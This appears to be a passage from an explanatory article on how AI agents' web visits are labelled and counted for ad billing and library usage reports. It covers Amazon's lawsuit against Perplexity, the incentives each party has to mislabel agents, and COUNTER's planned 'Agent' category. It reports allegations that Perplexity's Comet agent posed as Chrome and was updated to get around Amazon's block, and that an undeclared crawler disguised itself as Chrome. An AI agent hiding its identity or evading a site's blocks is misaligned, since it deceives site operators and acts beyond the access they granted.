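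A website that charges advertisers for each agent that fetches an ad could earn more by sending scripts that identify themselves as ChatGPT-User. Website owners in AdSense had the same incentive to click on their own ads in 2003, but those clicks had to look human. An advertiser could ask for proof that each request carried the agent operator's signature, but it would still have to trust the website's count or pay for an audit.

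### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns whether an agent may pass as its user. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon had set up a technical block in August, and it alleged that Perplexity released an update within a day to get around it. The claims rest on federal and California laws against unauthorised access to computers.

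Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the user's permissions and need not identify itself separately. It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing customers ads and sponsored results than about making shopping easier. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, which compete with Perplexity's.

Amazon also argued in the complaint that it has to detect agents' views and remove them before billing advertisers, because its contracts entitle them to pay only for human impressions. It therefore had to build new detection, which it presented as one of the harms done by agents that hide. Amazon was in effect telling a court that an agent's view should not count, at least under its present contracts, even though counting it would have brought in money. It also had a reason to take this position, since the opposite one would have been awkward to defend to its advertisers.

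In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. A preliminary injunction reflects who seems likely to win and does not settle the case, and Chesney's reasoning concerned password-protected accounts, not public pages. If courts adopt that reasoning, a delegation credential signed by the user would not get an agent into a shop without the shop's consent. The ruling did not decide whether agents' ad views are valid.

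### What each party gains from a wrong label

Amazon's position shows that a company's view of agents can depend on which part of its business they affect. Over-labelling means treating people, or agents acting for real customers, as bots to be excluded, while under-labelling means letting agents pass as people. In the table, "documented" means that a public record shows the payment or the conduct, not that anyone has shown that the payment changed a label.

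| Party | Gain from over-labelling | Gain from under-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | A stronger case for charging AI companies (inferred) | Payment for each ad view (documented) |
| Ad platforms | Advertisers' trust in strict filtering (inferred) | A fee on each ad view (documented) |
| Verification companies | Demand for tools that detect AI (sales documented, effect on labels inferred) | Fewer complaints from websites that pay them (inferred) |
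| Security and delivery networks | More visitors to block or charge (both services documented, effect on labels inferred) | Fewer complaints from shops that lose customers (inferred) |
| AI companies | Little, unless the label falls on a rival's agent (inferred) | Entry to sites that refuse declared agents (documented) |
| Retailers with their own agents | Fewer customers lost to rival agents (inferred, and alleged by Perplexity) | Sales to people who shop through any agent (inferred) |

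Publishers could gain from mislabeling people as bots or bots as people. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September 2026 to support a bill that would require AI scraping bots to identify themselves. A publisher that wants AI companies to pay for its articles needs to know who is taking them, but its advertising department loses revenue each time a visitor turns out to be software. Adalytics saw the websites of Adweek and Ad Age, two advertising trade magazines, serve bots ads for the Trade Desk's own services, whether out of carelessness or greed.

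AI companies have the clearest motive to under-label, because many websites turn away agents that identify themselves. Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, has reported that Perplexity's declared crawler made 20–25 million requests a day, while an undeclared one that looked like Chrome made another 3–6 million. Those figures cover crawlers, not Comet's shopping.

Delivery networks often decide for websites how to treat agents, so the networks' own interests matter, though these are inferred. Cloudflare sells protection from bots and also runs services through which AI companies can pay publishers. Both businesses grow if websites believe that agents are numerous and need managing. Customers would complain if a network turned away too many real shoppers, but a small website on a free plan may never learn whom the default settings turned away.

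DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues in AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that agents acting for consumers are a "legitimate, high-intent audience" and should be measured under separate definitions. He also wants agents to identify themselves and independent companies to verify them. DoubleVerify charges mostly by the number of ads it measures, so it would benefit from having a second audience to measure. He could still be right that "invalid" is the wrong word for a visit that ends in a purchase.

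### How libraries plan to count agents

Academic libraries are moving towards a separate category for agent visits. COUNTER Metrics, which maintains the standard publishers use to report how often a library's readers open journals and databases, issued draft guidelines on AI use in December 2025 and consulted librarians, publishers and technology companies. According to NISO's *COUNTER Metrics Releases Findings from AI Usage Consultation* (2026), the responses showed a need for a new access method, "Agent", in the reports. Respondents also wanted user-initiated activity reported separately from other bot activity, so that librarians could judge what a subscription was worth.

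Libraries can accept this more easily than advertisers because they usually pay for a subscription, not for each view. Suppose a university pays $10,000 a year for a set of journals. Its students and staff open 2,000 articles themselves, and their AI agents open another 500. The library can calculate a cost of $5 per use without the agents or $4 with them, and decide at renewal which figure is fairer. Counting the agents' views does not change this year's bill. The publisher would prefer the larger total because it makes the subscription look like better value, but it can't benefit until renewal.

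Publishers produce the COUNTER reports, and they will still have trouble recognising agents, because an agent in a student's browser uses the same university login as the student. If a publisher misses an agent, its view goes into the ordinary column and the journal looks slightly more popular with human readers than it is.

An "agent" column in an advertiser's report would need a price as well as a definition. The price would be zero for the sock brand, which is paying for people to see its ad, but Ally Bank has already agreed to pay Time for agent readers.
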